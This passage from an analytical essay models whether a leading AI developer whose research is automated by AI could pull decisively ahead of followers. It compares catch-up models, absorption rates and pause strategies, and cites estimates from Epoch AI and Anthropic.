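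Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead can also become decisive without a sudden jump. If technology advances ten times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead gives as large an advantage as a thirty-year lead did then. Kokotajlo presented this as an argument by analogy, and at best one argument among many. It fails if knowledge also leaks ten times faster.

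### How much the leader could speed up

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens if AI systems can do all AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these would improve the software again. Progress could therefore accelerate without new chips. But improvements also get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

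Researchers measure this with a number *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If each doubling of software quality also doubles the amount of research the AI systems do, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If the first takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months when *r* is 1, about 23 months when it is 1.25, and more than eight years when it is 0.8. Nobody has measured *r* for research that AI systems do alone. Eth and Davidson think the evidence so far on how research effort has improved algorithms is compatible with runaway growth.

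The same calculation shows how a constant lag in time can produce a growing gap in capability. If two projects follow the 1.25 path five months apart, the leader is about 2.4 times as capable as the follower after the leader's first five months, and about 12 times as capable when the leader completes its tenth doubling. The gap grows even though neither project is better at research than the other was at the same stage. Bostrom's one-year example shows the same effect with faster acceleration.

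In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. The result depends on *r*, on how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, on how well many AI researchers can work in parallel, and on how far today's software is from the best possible. If the leader got close to that limit, followers could close the gap even without copying any faster.

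Faster research doesn't shorten every stage of AI development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI capability and its effect on research productivity, because developers first have to train, test and deploy the improved system. If a new model takes three months of research and three months of training, making the research ten times faster shortens the cycle from 6 months to 3.3, so developers produce new models only 1.8 times as fast.

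Eth and Davidson consider two possible bottlenecks, training time and experiments that need a lot of computing power, and conclude that there may be ways around both. For example, a company could keep improving a model it has already trained. But each workaround has to succeed with a limited supply of chips, and a tenfold speed-up of the whole research process is a much stronger assumption than a tenfold speed-up of the thinking alone.

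### Gan's follower

Gan's formula for catch-up time comes from a simplified model in which research proceeds at a steady pace. His full model covers a period in which AI does more and more of the work. That period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. That group's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive over those 18 months for the same amount of compute. Compute also doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. As a result, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of his capability scale and three months to cover the second.

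In Gan's full model, as in the simplified one, the follower advances each month through its own research and by absorbing a fixed share of the gap through diffusion. This absorption rate, δ, is 10.6 per cent. In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months.

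The 81 per cent isn't a measurement, because Gan chose the follower's research speed and absorption rate to fit the assumed lag and catch-up time. In the simplified model, if *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own, then

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

A catch-up time of twice the lag requires a *u* of about 3.9, which makes diffusion 80 per cent of the total. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, diffusion's share would be 94 per cent with a lag of four months and 58 per cent with a lag of eight. The large role of diffusion is therefore another way of stating the assumption that a follower needs twice its lag to catch up.

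Gan also calculated what would happen if the follower did more of its own research and borrowed less. In every row of the table, the follower is six months behind when the leader stops.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's research pace relative to the leader's | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
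| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing. It starts six months behind but reaches the leader's present level in less than six months, because it now has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

The 12-month figure assumes a very weak follower, whose own research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. By Gan's rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at about 0.32 times the leader's pace and catch up in roughly eight to nine months. If the leading Chinese projects have that much compute, a leader that relied on 12 months would overestimate how long it could pause by about a third or more.

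A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the simplified model, the gap between a leader advancing at pace *v* and a follower doing research at pace *a* settles at

(*v* − *a*)/δ

The follower overtakes only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower would by research alone. With Gan's numbers, the leader can avoid this by devoting just 0.86 per cent of its compute to making its AI more capable, compared with the 50 per cent it devotes at full speed. If it devotes 0.5 per cent, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

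Even a follower that overtakes the leader may not finish first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going and overtakes it. By the time the leader restarts, it has accumulated enough compute to complete the whole transition by month 39.6, ahead of the follower, which has nobody left to borrow from. Being overtaken would still matter if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm.

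The model's constant absorption rate is questionable. AI makes both sides' research ten times as productive, yet the follower still absorbs 10.6 per cent of the gap a month. AI that can do original research should presumably also be able to work out how someone else's AI model was built.

### The same speed-up with different followers

A hypothetical example shows how much this assumption matters. Capability doubles every four months and the follower trails by five months, so the leader is about 2.4 times (2^(5/4)) as capable. Then AI takes over the research, and the leader progresses ten times faster, doubling its capability about every 12 days.

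If the lag stays at five months, the leader will be 12.5 doublings ahead, or about 5,800 times as capable. Bostrom assumes a constant lag, in which the follower goes through the same stages at the same speed but later.

In the Nelson–Phelps model, the ratio instead settles at 1 + *g*/φ, where *g* is the leader's growth rate and φ is the follower's absorption rate. A ratio of 2.4 before the speed-up means *g*/φ was about 1.4. If *g* rises tenfold and φ doesn't change, the ratio rises to about 15 and the lag falls to 1.6 months. If φ also rises tenfold, the ratio stays at 2.4 and the lag falls to half a month.

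| After the speed-up | Leader's capability ÷ follower's | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lag stays fixed | 5,800 | 5 months | 5 months |
| The absorption rate stays fixed | 15 | 1.6 months | 36 months |
| Absorption becomes ten times faster | 2.4 | 0.5 months | 3.2 months |

The last two catch-up times are for coming within 1 per cent of the leader.

A follower that is further behind can catch up sooner once the leader stops. A follower with a fixed lag is thousands of times less capable than the leader, but it is improving as quickly as the leader did, so it catches up in five months. A follower with a fixed absorption rate trails by only 1.6 months but takes three years to catch up. A leader deciding whether it could safely pause would want to know which kind of follower it had, and it couldn't determine this from the capability ratio or the lag.

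The ratio also depends on how long the speed-up lasts. If it lasted one month, the ratio would reach 11 with a fixed lag and 8 with a fixed absorption rate. The difference between 5,800 and 15 appears only if progress stays ten times faster for about five months. Those five months would bring as much progress as four years at the old pace, and the leader might reach the limits of what better software can achieve before then.

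The figure of 5,800 refers to a quantity that doubles regularly, such as the compute that an older method would need to produce the same model. It does not mean 5,800 times as much power. On a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, where regular doublings look like a straight line, the gap would be ten times as large as before. Whether a gap of that size would be decisive depends on what the leader could do with the extra capability, which none of these models covers.

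### What could keep the follower behind

Secrecy is the most obvious way for a leader to slow its followers' learning. The leader could keep its best model for its own research, so that nobody else could train on the model's outputs or use it to write code. An AI that does research also can't resign and join a competitor, as a human researcher can. But the leader would have less to sell, and in Gan's full-speed scenario, customers use 45 per cent of its compute. It would have to replace the lost revenue from another source or settle for selling an older model.

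In Gan's model, secrecy that halves the absorption rate lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, such as by restricting its access to chips, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Both results depend on the lag and catch-up time assumed throughout the model.

Theft would be more damaging than it is now, because a spy who steals a model that does AI research gets a research workforce as well as a product. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one reader asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might be written for different hardware. Neither problem seems likely to delay a well-equipped rival for long, but the rival would still need enough chips to run many copies of the stolen model.

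Compute would matter more if AI did the research. Today a company with fewer chips can still hire excellent researchers, but once AI does the work, the number of researchers also depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI warns that the companies with the most compute could run more of the best AI systems on their own research and widen the gap in capability, even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Diminishing returns would limit this effect. Under Gan's rule, ten times as much compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast.

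The time a training run takes sets a minimum for the follower's lag, but it also limits the leader, which has to train its own models. It is hard to see how the leader could advance ten times faster while every run still took months. If it found a way to shorten its runs, or to keep improving without new ones, the follower could in time use the same method. The lag could therefore stay fixed during a tenfold speed-up only if the leader also kept that method secret.

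### What could help the follower catch up

A follower's AI could speed up the steps that take people the longest when they copy a model. It could read everything published about the leader's system, propose explanations of how it works and test many of them. It would be weaker than the leader's AI, but a follower five months behind would still have a model good enough to do research if the leader had one five months ago. Progress is also easier to check in copying than in original research, because the follower knows the goal and can compare its results with a finished product.

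If the leader sells access to its model, the follower could use it for research too. Both would then speed up, as Hanson expected, although the leader could still use better versions earlier and run more copies of them.

The leader's own work may also get harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses the term "frontier hardness" for the decline in how much each improvement effort achieves as capability advances. A follower works on problems the leader has already solved, so it hasn't reached the hardest ones. The feedback could then be weak for the leader but still strong for the follower, which would narrow the gap without any copying.

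Finally, a leader with a dangerous system may choose to slow down. In Gan's model, the second half of the transition takes three months at full speed and carries three quarters of the assumed risk of catastrophe, so a cautious leader would most want extra time then. But if it slows down then, a less cautious follower can catch up when both systems are at their most capable. Spreading the delay over the whole transition leaves the leader less exposed to being caught.

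### How much AI speeds up research now

None of these acceleration scenarios describes the leading companies yet. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the advantage frontier companies get from using their own AI in research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of AI development, which doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up or short bursts of faster work. This was Anthropic's assessment of itself, and the result may depend on what it counts as progress.

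Test scores offer a rough outside check on whether progress has accelerated. The frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a doubling of that pace would mean about 28. Because the 14 points are an average over two years, a recent acceleration could go unnoticed, but a tenfold one would be hard to miss.

Some observers think the speed-up already gives certain companies an edge. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentary on the AI industry, coding agents are driving the acceleration of AI research, and Anthropic's lead was especially strong in coding agents. But Anthropic sells its agent, Claude Code, so engineers at other companies can use it too. Anthropic's private advantage is limited to its unreleased models and the number of copies it can run. Its staff had a head start of at least six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview,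 which matters little if the model makes research 20 per cent faster, but a great deal if it makes research ten times faster.

Past changes of pace offer a weak hint about how followers would respond. The frontier's pace on the index more than doubled when reasoning models arrived. If followers' absorption had sped up equally, their lag should have fallen by more than half. Instead, Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, which looks more like a fixed lag. However, the earlier average mixes months before and after the change, and SemiAnalysis found a shrinking lag with other tests. Followers also had to learn a new technique at the time, and their own AI could do little to help them.

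AI-assisted research would provide a better test if it actually doubled the leaders' pace. A follower's lag of six months would stay at about six if AI had not sped up copying, and fall to about three if AI had sped up copying as much as invention. Analysts would have to date the leaders' models from when the leaders' staff first used them, not from their release.
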